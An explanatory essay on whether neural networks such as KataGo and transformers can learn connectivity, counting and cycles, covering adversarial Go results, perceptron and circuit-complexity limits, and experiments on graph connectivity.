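# Can neural networks perform at superhuman level without learning connectivity, counting and cycles?

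## What it would mean for a strong network to lack a concept

The strongest programs for the board game Go combine a neural network with a search through possible moves, and they have outplayed the best humans since 2016. They can still lose when a large group of their stones forms a loop, because they may let an opponent capture the group when an amateur would have saved it.

The weakness came to light when Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program. One possible explanation is that KataGo never learned what a loop is. This could mean several things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. Telling these meanings apart requires a little knowledge of Go and of how a network computes.

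### Chains, liberties and eyes

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. Stones of one color that touch along the grid lines form a chain. The empty points next to a chain are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's chain captures it and removes all its stones from the board.

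In this example from the bottom of a small Go board, columns run from A to E and rows are numbered upward. Black has stones on A2, B2, C2, D2, B1 and D1, which connect to form one chain. White surrounds it with stones on E1, E2 and all of row 3. The chain has two liberties left, A1 and C1, and each is an eye, an empty space that the chain encloses. A white stone on either point would have no liberties while Black still had the other, so White gains nothing by playing there. Black is therefore safe unless it fills one of its own eyes. If Black plays C1, A1 becomes the last liberty, and White can play there and capture all seven stones.

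Players use "group" more loosely than "chain", to mean one or more chains of a color that work together to survive. A cyclic group forms a ring around some enemy stones. If it lacks two eyes and has enemy stones outside as well as inside, its life usually depends on a race to fill liberties. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) explain that in the positions that beat the programs, an amateur wins this race by capturing the stones inside the ring before the ring is captured. They call this trivial because the stones inside have few liberties and no way to defend themselves.

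### From layers to moves

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the error on examples. The calculation runs in layers, each using the results of the one before, and the number of layers is the network's depth.

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) describes KataGo's network, which is mostly convolutional. The network keeps a list of numbers for every point on the board. A 3x3 convolution computes a point's new list from the old lists of that point and its eight neighbors, so information travels one point per layer. Wu compared this process to a game of telephone in a comment on the essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*.

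KataGo's first layer reaches two points outward, and each later block of two convolutions adds two more. A six-block network therefore carries information 14 points, but the board is 18 steps across. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page warns that a six-block network has too few layers to cover the whole board, and may be unusually weak with very large groups and capturing races. The 20 blocks at the end of Wu's main training run reach 42 points, which is enough to cross the board in a straight line, though a winding chain can be longer.

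Other operations carry information across the board without this relay. Global pooling computes the average and maximum of a quantity over the whole board and feeds the results back to every point. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains that he added it early because AlphaZero, the DeepMind design on which KataGo builds, had no component that could process the whole board at once. Attention, the central operation in the transformer networks behind today's language models, gives each position a weighted average over all the others, with weights that depend on the positions' content.

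Even when one layer can access the whole input, computing a property of that input can take much more. An average over the board is enough to recover the number of black stones, but not which of them touch. Following a chain from stone to stone takes a series of steps that each depend on the previous one, and the network's depth limits how many it can take unless it learns a shortcut. KataGo gets some help because its input marks every stone whose chain has one, two or three liberties, but it has to compute larger counts itself.

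The network has two main outputs. The policy output gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value output estimates the chance of winning. KataGo then runs a tree search, trying out moves, replies and replies to those. At each position in the tree it follows the move $c$ with the highest score

$$V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1+N(c)}$$

Here $V(c)$ is the average predicted result of the positions examined after that move, $P(c)$ is the policy's probability for it, and $N(c)$ is the number of times the search has already tried it. The first term is larger for moves that have led to good predicted results so far, and the second is larger for moves that have a high policy probability but have rarely been tried. The number of positions the search examines before KataGo plays a move is called the number of visits. KataGo learns by playing itself. Training shifts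 the policy toward the moves the search favored and the value prediction toward the actual winner.

Search corrects many of the network's mistakes, because playing out a line of moves can expose a bad first guess. But the same network evaluates every position in the line until the game ends. If its value output rates a doomed group as safe in each of these positions, the search repeats the error until it reaches the capture or comes close to it.

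### Properties that no small region settles

A property is global if no bounded local region of the input is enough to determine it. Connectivity is global because two points are connected if an unbroken path joins them, and a single missing link anywhere along a long path can change the answer even when the rest of the picture stays the same. A total count is also global, and so is parity, which is whether a count is odd or even. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) describes parity as in a sense the most sensitive yes-or-no function of a string of bits, because flipping any one bit flips the answer.

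Lotfi, Fini and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-Sketch*, put a number on this. They cut an image into patches, and the task's globality degree is the size of the smallest set of patches that carries enough information about the correct answer. With $Y$ for the answer and $X_S$ for the contents of a set $S$ of patches, that is

$$k^* = \min\{\,|S| : I(X_S; Y) \geq \alpha\,\}$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much seeing those patches reduces uncertainty about the answer, and $\alpha$ is a chosen threshold. Recognizing a cat has a low degree, since one patch with whiskers makes "cat" much more likely. The cycles task has a high degree. Each input has $2n$ points joined into either one ring or two rings of $n$, and the connections of any $n-1$ points carry no information about whether there is one ring or two.

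The measure is stricter than the plain definition of a global property. Whether Black has more stones on the board than White depends on every point, but almost any region gives some evidence, because a local surplus of black stones makes an overall surplus more likely. If each item is a fair coin toss, hiding even one of them leaves no evidence about parity. Where partial evidence is available, a network can perform well by using it and may never need to compute the property itself.

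Cyclic structure has two largely unrelated senses. In a graph (a set of points and the links between them) or on a Go board, a cycle is a path that returns to its starting point. In wrap-around arithmetic, the count returns to its starting value, as on a clock, where three hours after eleven is two. *On Locality and Length Generalization in Visual Reasoning* (Madan, Haresh and colleagues, 2026) tests the arithmetic kind with pictures of switches joined by arrows. The task is to follow the arrows and keep a running count, adding one at each unpressed switch. A pressed switch changes adding to subtracting, or back again. The count wraps around, taking only the values 0, 1 and 2. Parity is the smallest case of such arithmetic, with two values instead of three. None of this requires finding a closed path, so skill at wrap-around arithmetic is no evidence of skill at finding loops. The term "cyclic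 group" is used for both senses, since it refers to the arithmetic in mathematics and to a loop of stones in Go.

### Four readings of "lacks the concept"

Tseng and colleagues write that the best Go programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes) that amateur humans easily learn". Their evidence is that the programs lost games, but those losses are consistent with at least four explanations of what is wrong inside the programs.

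The network may be unable to represent the property, meaning that no setting of its weights computes it. Only a proof can establish this, because nobody can try every setting, but a single working set of weights refutes it. The claim also has to specify the network's size because, as *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* notes, a large enough network can compute any yes-or-no function of a fixed number of bits. The interesting limits therefore concern networks whose depth or size is restricted while the inputs grow.

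A network may also lack a concept because training does not find suitable weights, even though they exist. The natural way to test this is to repeat training with different network sizes and starting weights. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) found that small transformers trained on parity failed to fit even their training examples, which points to an obstacle in the training process. A failed run alone is weak evidence, since another training recipe might have worked. Theory can sometimes provide stronger evidence. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) shows that a transformer with random starting weights almost surely has many inputs on which changing any single bit leaves the output unchanged. Parity has no such inputs, and the paper proves that transformers cannot learn it once the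 inputs are long enough.

A third possibility is that the network did well in training by learning a proxy rule, which agrees with the correct rule on nearly all the training data but differs elsewhere. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually clear example. Each puzzle lists some facts about Alice, some rules such as "if smart and cautious, sad", and a query, and the task is to decide whether the query follows. When every rule has a single condition, this is a question of connectivity, because the query follows only if a path of rules leads to it from a fact. The researchers first set the weights of BERT, a widely used language model, by hand. One layer parsed the text and each later layer carried out one step of deduction. This version solved every puzzle, so BERT can represent the correct rule.

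Zhang and colleagues then trained BERT in the ordinary way on several hundred thousand puzzles. On new puzzles from the same random generator, it scored 95.5 percent even at six steps of deduction, the hardest level. On puzzles from a second generator, which covered the same range of puzzles but drew them in different proportions, it scored 57.3 percent at that level, where guessing would score about 50 percent. The correct rule is the same for both generators, so the trained network was using something else. Zhang and colleagues point to statistical features such as the number of rules, because a query is more likely to follow when a puzzle has more rules. Training on both generators together restored the high scores, but a slight change to the second generator lowered accuracy at six steps to 55.2 percent.

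Ordinary test scores could not have revealed any of this. Only inputs on which a proxy rule and the correct rule disagree can expose the proxy, and someone has to think of those inputs or search for them. The adversary that beat KataGo was, in effect, a search for such inputs.

The last possibility is that the network holds the information but does not use it. Behavior alone cannot settle this, so researchers have to examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, and ideally change them to see whether the output changes too. As a first step, Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differed by one stone, so that a loop was closed in one and open in the other. The activations were fairly similar through layer 25, but at layer 26 a few channels differed sharply (a channel is one of the numbers stored at every point on the board). Something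 in the network therefore responds to the difference, but the comparison does not establish whether the network represents loops, because it does not show what those channels compute or what altering them would do.

These accounts can overlap. When training fails to produce the correct rule, it often produces a proxy instead, and a network might follow a proxy while its activations contain traces of the right answer that it doesn't use.

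### Superhuman on average

"Superhuman" describes average strength against people, usually measured by Elo rating. Each player has one rating, and the difference between two players' ratings is used to predict their results. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo's network without search rates about 2,738, the level of a weak professional. With 512 visits per move, they estimated its rating at near 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the best human at the time. With that gap, KataGo would be expected to win about 98 games in 100.

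Wang and colleagues found a circle of wins in which their adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. A single number per player cannot describe such a circle. If $w(o)$ is a program's chance of beating opponent $o$, a rating summarizes something like the average of $w(o)$ over the opponents the program normally meets. Whether the program has bad weaknesses depends on the minimum of $w(o)$ over all the opponents it could meet, which can be low even when the average is high. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* withholds the word "superhuman" altogether because of this minimum. A commenter objected that people were winning with a strategy that a machine had used considerable computation to find for them.

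Tseng and colleagues propose a worst-case standard that compares a system with people. A system is human-robust if an all-knowing observer could find no point at which a person of ordinary skill, taking over some of its decisions without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately do substantially better. KataGo fails this test whenever an amateur could take over and capture the stones inside the ring.

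A program can lack a concept with almost no effect on its rating. Suppose a program loses every game in which a certain shape appears, and the shape comes up by chance in one game in a thousand. This would cause at most one extra loss per thousand games, which is too few to noticeably change the program's rating and gives training only a weak signal for correcting the flaw. But an opponent who can create the shape on purpose will win nearly every time.

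## What mathematics proves about connectivity, counting and cycles

Since Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969, mathematicians have proved that some kinds of network cannot represent certain global properties. Each result applies to one kind of network and assumes a limit on it, such as how many pixels a unit can depend on or how many layers the network has. The implications for a Go program depend largely on those limits.

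### Detectors of limited size

A perceptron is a network with a single layer of detectors. Each detector $\varphi$ depends on some of the pixels of a black-and-white picture $X$ and outputs 1 or 0. The perceptron multiplies each output by a weight $\alpha_\varphi$ and answers yes if the total is positive:

$$\sum_{\varphi} \alpha_\varphi\,\varphi(X) > 0$$

A detector can apply any rule to its pixels, however complicated. Minsky and Papert limited only the number of pixels it reads. They defined the order of a property as the smallest $k$ for which some perceptron computes it with detectors that each read at most $k$ pixels.

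Some properties of whole shapes have a low order. In *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, Minsky and Papert show that convexity has an order of at most three. A shape fails to be convex if it contains two points but not some point on the line between them, so it is enough to check points three at a time. Connectedness has no finite order, which means that any fixed size of detector is too small for some larger picture. According to DeLiang Wang (2000), the order grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of pixels.

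Parity is even harder. According to *Minsky and Papert’s Analysis*, a chapter of university course notes, the most important result in *Perceptrons* is that parity on $n$ pixels has order $n$, so at least one detector has to cover the entire picture.

Suppose detectors of at most $k$ pixels can compute parity. Rearranging a picture's pixels does not change how many are black, so the perceptron's total, averaged over every possible rearrangement, still has the right sign. This average depends only on the number of black pixels, $m$, and is a polynomial in $m$ of degree at most $k$. It must be positive when $m$ is odd and zero or negative when $m$ is even, so it switches $n$ times as $m$ goes from 0 to $n$. Only a polynomial of degree $n$ or more can do that, so $k$ must be at least $n$.

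Small detectors can nevertheless compute one fact about a picture's overall structure exactly. Count the black pixels, the pairs of black pixels that share a side, and the 2x2 squares that are entirely black. Then

$$\text{pixels} - \text{pairs} + \text{squares} = \text{components} - \text{holes}$$

The right-hand side is the picture's Euler number. A component is a connected group of black pixels, which connect only through their sides, as stones do in Go. A hole is a connected group of white pixels surrounded by black pixels. White pixels connect diagonally as well as through their sides.

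*Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) derives this from Euler's formula for drawings on a flat page. Each black pixel becomes a point, and a link joins each pair of neighbors. The links divide the page into regions, and the formula gives points − links + regions = components + 1. The outside of the drawing counts as one region, which cancels the 1 on the right-hand side. Every other region is either a full 2x2 square or a hole, and moving the holes to the right-hand side gives the identity.

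The following three pictures all have nine black pixels and an Euler number of 1.

| Picture | Pixels | Pairs | Squares | Euler number | Components | Holes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid 3x3 block | 9 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ring of eight pixels, plus one separate pixel | 9 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Straight line of nine pixels | 9 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The Euler number is the same for the solid block as for the ring and its stray pixel, because the ring's hole cancels out the extra component. The individual totals differ between those two pictures, but all three are the same for the straight line as for the ring and its stray pixel. No weighting of the totals can therefore separate this second pair, even though only the line is connected. Detectors for the ring's corners would separate it, but the theorem guarantees that for any fixed detector size, there are other pairs that detectors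 of that size cannot separate. Minsky and Papert also proved that the Euler number is essentially the only topological information that detectors of bounded size can provide.

If a picture has no holes, its Euler number is the number of components, so a perceptron can tell whether the picture is connected from a weighted sum of the outputs of 2x2 detectors. A network that learned this proxy rule from pictures without holes would make no mistakes on such pictures but could fail on pictures with holes.

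### One ring or two

Parity, connectivity and cycles are closely related. Arrange $n$ pairs of points in a circle, each with an upper and a lower point, and take a string of $n$ bits, one for each gap between neighboring pairs. If the bit is 0, link upper to upper and lower to lower across the gap. If it is 1, link upper to lower and lower to upper.

A path that starts at an upper point and follows the links once around the circle returns to its starting point if it has crossed an even number of times. It has then closed a ring of $n$ points, and the other $n$ points form a second ring. If it has crossed an odd number of times, it arrives at the lower point instead and needs another lap to close, which makes one ring of $2n$ points. The graph is therefore connected exactly when the number of 1s is odd. Anything that can decide connectivity for every graph can also compute parity, after a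 trivial rewriting of the input, so limits on computing parity also apply to connectivity.

Three pairs with no crossings form two triangles, and a single crossing turns them into one ring of six nodes. The pair of triangles and the ring are also the standard example of two graphs that a plain graph network cannot distinguish.

A message-passing graph network stores a list of numbers at each point of a graph. In every round, each point receives its neighbors' lists and combines them with its own, using the same rule everywhere. After the last round, the network pools all the lists into one answer. Suppose all the points start with the same list. In both the ring of six and the two triangles, every point has two neighbors, so it receives two copies of the same message and computes the same new list as every other point. After any number of rounds, all six lists are identical and are the same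 in both graphs, so the network must give both graphs the same answer, regardless of how many layers it has, how wide they are or how long it is trained.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *How Powerful Are Graph Neural Networks?*, proved more generally that no message-passing network can distinguish two graphs that the classical Weisfeiler-Leman test cannot. The test gives every point the same color, then repeatedly recolors the points according to the colors of their neighbors. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?*, showed that message-passing networks can count star shapes, in which one central point has several neighbors, but not triangles. The example above shows why, since the ring of six contains no triangles and the other graph contains two.

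In this kind of network, a point on a ring receives the same messages as a point on an endless line, because nothing marks a message that has travelled all the way around the ring. If the network adds up quantities carried by the messages, it may count the same thing twice.

Unique labels remove the obstacle, since a point can then detect that its own label has come back to it. *What Graph Neural Networks Cannot Learn* (Loukas, 2020) shows that with labels and enough layers, a message-passing network can compute anything a computer can. But for several problems, including detecting cycles, the network's depth multiplied by its width (how many numbers each point stores) has to grow as a power of the size of the graph.

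The symmetry argument does not apply to a Go network, because a convolution has separate weights for the left and right neighbors, and the edges of the board make different points distinguishable. Distance still constrains the network. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) describes the natural local method for testing whether two points of a maze are connected. A signal spreads from one point along the open paths until it reaches the other or stops. This takes time proportional to the length of the path.

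On a Go board, that path can be long. Suppose stones fill every other row of a 19 by 19 board, starting with the first, and a single stone joins each filled row to the next, alternating between the right and left ends. They form one chain of 199 stones whose two ends are 198 steps apart. KataGo's 20-block network reaches only 42 points by convolution, so it would need its global pooling, or some shortcut, to get the right answer. No sensible game produces such a chain, but a long winding group raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

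### Why fixed depth may rule out connectivity

Attention removes the limit on distance, because every position in a transformer can draw on every other position in a single layer. Theorists compare transformers with circuits of simple logic gates to find out what transformers still cannot do. A circuit's depth, like a transformer's, is the number of steps that must happen in sequence.

TC0 is the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input grows and whose number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates, which output 1 when at least a set number of their inputs are 1. Without threshold gates, the class is called AC0, which is strictly smaller because its circuits cannot determine whether most of their inputs are 1.

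William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in TC0 if the number of digits it uses for each value grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. As intuition for this result, Altabaa and colleagues explain that attention computes weighted averages over all positions, and threshold circuits can do the necessary sums and divisions in constant depth. Each transformer layer therefore becomes a fixed number of layers of gates, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers becomes a circuit of constant depth.

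The class L contains the problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input size, which is enough to hold a few counters or place markers. Deciding whether two points of a graph are connected is in L, and it is as hard as any problem in L. The number of possible states of a computer with so little memory grows only as a power of the input size. If we draw a point for each state and link it to the state that comes next, the computer answers yes exactly when its starting state is connected to its "yes" state. Every problem in L can therefore be turned into a connectivity problem. If TC0 contained connectivity, it would contain all of L, and the two classes would be equal.

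This is why a fixed-depth transformer cannot decide connectivity at every size unless TC0 equals L. The same kind of argument works for mazes, which are grids where each point can be linked only to its immediate neighbors. *The Lagrangian Brain* uses a 2009 result by Allender and colleagues that connectivity in a maze is hard for NC1. This class lies between TC0 and L, and its circuits have two-input gates and logarithmic depth. If a fixed-depth transformer could decide connectivity in mazes of every size, TC0 would equal NC1.

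Neither equality has been disproved, so both results are conditional. *Hardness of "Infinite Energy" Puzzles* (2026) sets out the known order as AC0 ⊆ TC0 ⊆ L ⊆ P, where P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows as a power of the input size. Only the first inclusion comes with a proof that the two classes differ. *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online catalogue of open problems, still listed the separation of TC0 from NC1 as open in August 2026. The entry also gives an idea of how much is missing. A threshold circuit of depth $d$ that computes parity needs at least about

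$$n^{1+c^{-d}}$$

connections, where $c$ is about 2.41. At depth five, this is $n^{1.012}$, which is barely more than one connection per input. A bound of the same form for every $c$ greater than 1, on a problem as hard as any in NC1, would separate the two classes.

AI systems settled many open problems in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but whether TC0 differs from NC1 or L seems to remain open. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists among OpenAI's October results a proof that random choices add no power to a computer with logarithmic memory. That theorem concerns L but does not separate it from TC0. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture P ≠ NP. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes that the proof gives no technique for separating traditional complexity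 classes. *The Lagrangian Brain*, also from November, still assumes for its result that TC0 and NC1 are different.

Experts disagree about how soon the larger questions will be settled. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), sees no good approach to P versus NP, whereas Scott Aaronson, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), expects that P and NP will soon be proved different. Such a proof would not by itself separate TC0 from L, because both classes lie inside P.

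For one kind of transformer, the limit doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture. *LED* (2026) notes that a fixed-depth transformer that stores its numbers with a constant number of digits can solve only problems in AC0. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that parity lies outside AC0, and the construction with crossed links shows that connectivity does too. Real networks do store their numbers with a constant number of digits, but the proof shows only that they must fail at some input length, which may be far longer than any input they receive in practice.

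### More depth, or more steps

A modest amount of extra depth is enough to remove the barrier. The method is to double the length of the paths under consideration at every stage. Let $R_t(i,j)$ be true if a path of at most $2^t$ links joins points $i$ and $j$. Then

$$R_{t+1}(i,j) = \text{there is a point } k \text{ with } R_t(i,k) \text{ and } R_t(k,j)$$

Each stage checks all possible midpoints $k$ at the same time. The shortest path between two connected points in a graph with $n$ points has fewer than $n$ links, so about $\log_2 n$ stages are enough. The chain of 199 stones takes eight stages instead of 198 steps.

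Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer can carry out such a computation by repeating the same block of layers about $\log_2 n$ times. They calculate that 32 layers are enough for graphs with up to 128 points, and 80 for up to 2.1 billion. By these figures, each doubling of the graph takes two more layers, so 36 layers would be enough for the 361 points of a Go board.

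Besides depth, the construction needs blank positions in the input as working space, one for every combination of two endpoints and a midpoint. A Go board would require about 47 million of them. Merrill and Sabharwal describe the limit at 80 layers as practically unbounded. That is fair for depth, but no computer could hold the working space for a graph of that size. Their result shows that depth need not be the obstacle, but leaves open whether a network of practical width could do the same computation.

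Blank positions give a transformer more working space, but they cannot replace depth. According to *Looped Transformers* (2026), a transformer of fixed depth stays within TC0 even if the number of blank positions grows as any power of the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal show that, under the same kind of conjecture, a fixed-depth transformer would need its width to grow faster than any power of the input length to make up for the missing depth.

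There is also evidence that logarithmic depth is necessary. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) credits Sanford and colleagues with showing in 2024 that it is necessary and sufficient for connectivity. They treat a transformer as a set of computers with small memories that exchange messages in rounds, one or a few rounds per layer. Their argument relies on a different conjecture, that such computers need about $\log n$ rounds to tell one ring of $n$ points from two rings of half the size. Theorists therefore believe this task is hard for transformers, and message-passing networks fail at it too.

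Chain of thought also provides sequential steps. When a language model writes intermediate text, each new token becomes input to the next pass through the layers, so that pass can build on the results of the last one. A model could find a chain of stones by writing down one stone, then adding unlisted neighbors until none remain. It could compute parity by reading the bits in order and writing the running parity after each one.

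*LED* notes that a transformer stays within TC0 if the number of chain-of-thought steps is proportional to $\log n$, and Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that the number has to grow faster than that to solve connectivity. With no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can simulate any computation. KataGo writes no intermediate text. Its search applies the network many times, but each evaluation starts from a board position, so it cannot continue tracing a chain of stones where the previous one stopped.

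### Counting and sensitivity

Counting needs much less depth than connectivity, because a single attention layer can average over the whole input. That average is enough to compute majority, which is whether more than half the bits are 1. Parity, which is whether the number of 1s is odd, is also in TC0, so the TC0 limit on transformers does not rule it out. Parity is difficult because the network has to distinguish between nearly equal averages.

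Hahn (2020), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved two limits on transformers' ability to compute parity. If each attention unit can draw on only one position at a time, a transformer cannot compute parity for inputs of every length. With ordinary attention and fixed weights, changing one bit in an input of length $n$ moves the output by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Because changing any bit flips the parity, the network's predictions get closer to chance as the input gets longer. Majority is less affected, since a single bit matters only when the numbers of 0s and 1s are nearly equal.

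Hahn and Rofin (2024) carried this over to training in *Why Are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* They used the average sensitivity of a function $f$, which is the average number of bits that would change the answer if flipped:

$$as_n(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\big|\{\,i : f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i})\,\}\big|$$

Here $x$ is a random string of $n$ bits, and $x^{\oplus i}$ is the same string with bit $i$ flipped. For 101 bits, the average sensitivity of parity is 101, the maximum, and that of majority is about 8. Hahn and Rofin showed that when weights compute a highly sensitive function, small changes to those weights ruin the result. Training by small adjustments is unlikely to find such an isolated solution, even if it exists.

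In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) studied how transformers count one kind of token in a text that contains many kinds. If the network stores at least as many numbers per position as there are kinds of token, it can give each kind a separate slot, and averaging over the text then produces a complete tally. With fewer numbers, the slots overlap and the tallies get mixed together. Yehudai and colleagues argue that a transformer of limited size probably has no good way to avoid this. A Go board has only three kinds of point (black, white and empty), so this limit would not prevent a network from counting stones. Counting the liberties of one chain is harder, since the network first has to work out which stones belong to it.

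### From unbounded inputs to a 19 by 19 board

These theorems about depth and detector size describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, but a Go board has only 361 points. DeLiang Wang likewise notes that the perceptron theorem does not rule out a solution for any fixed picture size.

Small networks are enough for some global properties. *Do Neural Networks for Segmentation Understand Insideness?* (2022) constructs one that decides whether a pixel lies inside a closed curve. A horizontal line from the pixel to the edge of the picture crosses the curve an odd number of times if the pixel is inside and an even number if it is outside, so the network computes the parity of the crossings. It uses about $3C/2$ hidden units to find the parity of any count up to a limit $C$. For each even number, three units with thresholds just below, at and just above that number combine to give a nonzero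 output only there. On a 19 by 19 board, such a line can cross a ring of stones at most nine times, so about 15 units would be enough for the parity step. The rest of the network would still have to detect the crossings.

The theorems also use a strict standard of success, under which a network that is wrong on one board in a billion does not decide connectivity, even though it might never make a mistake in an ordinary game. The proofs do not establish how common the errors must be, or whether an opponent could bring about the positions where they occur. No theorem described here shows that a network of KataGo's size cannot represent loops on a 19 by 19 board.

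Whether suitable weights exist and whether training finds them are separate questions. Minsky drew this distinction in an online comment replying to the common claim that backpropagation, the standard method of training networks with several layers, had refuted *Perceptrons*. Almost all of the book is about whether suitable weights exist, which a training method cannot change. Minsky added that backpropagation improves the weights step by step and can get stuck.

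*Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) explains why step-by-step improvement can fail for global properties. If the correct answer is the parity of ten random bits, a network that has learned the parity of nine of them still does no better than guessing, so its accuracy doesn't show that it is close. The paper proves that under certain conditions, such as enough randomness in the starting weights, training cannot learn parity in a reasonable time. It also claims that carefully chosen starting weights, with enough memory and precision, make parity learnable. The paper warns of a similar difficulty for connectivity, depending on which graphs the training data contain.

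Theorems that a network can solve a task are therefore a poor guide to what it will learn. Altabaa and colleagues compared the predictions of seven theories with the performance of trained transformers, and found that predictions that a task would be hard were much more reliable than predictions that it would be easy. TC0 rules out only two of their 19 tasks, both about connectivity in graphs, and only if the usual conjectures hold. Small four-layer transformers failed at both, and learned eight of the 17 tasks that TC0 allows.

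## Experiments that train networks on connectivity, loops and counts

Even when some set of weights would implement the correct rule, training may produce a different one. Artificial tasks are good for testing which rule a network has learned, because researchers know the correct rule exactly and can generate inputs on which a likely proxy gives a different answer.

### Following paths or counting links

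In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 points, with an 8 percent chance of a link between any two points. The network had to predict for every pair of points whether a path joins them, and its answer for a graph counted as correct only if every prediction was right.

The networks were almost perfectly accurate on new random graphs. Ye and colleagues then tested them on graphs made of two separate chains of ten points, and on graphs made of two separate cliques of ten points (in a clique, every point is linked to every other). Accuracy fell to nearly zero on both. Neither an extensive search over training settings nor extra layers solved the problem.

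To explain the failure, they first worked out how a transformer could compute the correct answer. The input is a table $A$ with one row and one column per point. The entry $A_{ij}$ is 1 if points $i$ and $j$ share a link or are the same point, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the table by itself gives

$$(A^2)_{ij} = \sum_k A_{ik}A_{kj}$$

This counts the ways to get from $i$ to $j$ in two steps, where staying in place counts as a step. Higher powers count longer routes in the same way. In a chain of four points, the entry for the two ends is 0 in $A$ and $A^2$ but 1 in $A^3$, because the ends are three links apart. Two points are connected exactly when their entry is positive in some power of $A$.

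Attention can carry out these multiplications. Ye and colleagues analyzed a simplified transformer in which each layer appends its result to its input, instead of adding the two together. The first layer receives $h = [I, A]$, where $I$ is the table with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and computes

$$\tfrac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h\,W\,h^\top)\,h$$

Here $n$ is the number of points, $W$ contains the layer's weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. If $W$ leaves its input unchanged, the part in brackets is $I + A^2$, and multiplying it by $h$ gives $I + A^2$ and $A + A^3$. One layer can therefore follow paths of up to three links. The second layer multiplies three tables that each cover paths of up to three links, so it can follow paths of up to nine, and $L$ layers can follow paths of up to $3^L$.

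The diameter of a graph is the greatest distance between any two connected points. Ye and colleagues prove that if no weight is negative and the graphs are large enough, an $L$-layer network of this kind must fail on some graph with a diameter of $3^L + 1$. Their trained networks had the same limit, even though training could make weights negative. Two-layer networks on 24-point graphs were at least 99 percent accurate for pairs up to nine links apart, and three-layer networks on 64-point graphs for pairs up to 27 links apart, but neither was reliable for pairs farther apart. An ordinary two-layer transformer also had a limit of nine links.

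In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, doubling the size of the graph takes two more layers. In Ye and colleagues' network, a single layer can triple the distance because the list of numbers at each point has room for an entry about every other point. As a result, a trained network works for only one size of graph, so Ye and colleagues could test longer paths but not graphs with more points.

The two chains of ten points have a diameter of nine, so two layers are enough for them. The networks failed because training had produced a different rule. The correct answer does not depend on how the points are numbered. If a layer with no negative weights has the same symmetry, Ye and colleagues prove, its weights split into two parts. One part follows paths by multiplying tables. The other adds up values over all the points, which produces scores such as

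$$(AJA)_{ij} = d_i\,d_j$$

where $J$ is a table of 1s and $d_i$ is the number of links at point $i$, plus one. A network that relies on this part predicts a connection whenever both points have many links. This is a useful proxy on random graphs, where well-linked points usually belong to the same large component. It fails on two cliques, since every point has many links but more than half of the pairs are unconnected. On two chains, it gives the same score to any two interior points, whether or not they are on the same chain.

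The path-following and link-counting parts both grow early in training because both raise the scores of easy connected pairs. In a one-layer network on eight-point graphs, this phase took about 200 of 10,000 training steps. After that, the outcome depends on the training graphs. Disconnected graphs weaken the link-counting part because it predicts connections that do not exist. Connected graphs with a diameter above $3^L$ strengthen it because the path-following part cannot reach across them, so only link counting can reduce the error on their distant pairs.

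Ye and colleagues therefore removed every graph whose diameter was too large from the training data. In the one-layer network, the path-following part then made up nearly all of the total squared weights. They also trained an ordinary two-layer transformer on 20-point graphs with diameters of at most nine. It generalized to the two chains, while the same transformer trained on unfiltered graphs did not. A few graphs above the limit did no harm. The simplified network still answered perfectly on the chains when the path-following part made up more than roughly 90 percent of the squared weights.

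A network can also fail on longer paths because its training graphs were too easy. A one-layer network can follow three links, but when Ye and colleagues trained one only on graphs whose connected points were at most two links apart, it solved test chains of two links and failed on chains of three. This may be why extra layers did not help in the first experiment. Three layers can follow 27 links, but no path in the 20-point training graphs needed more than 19.

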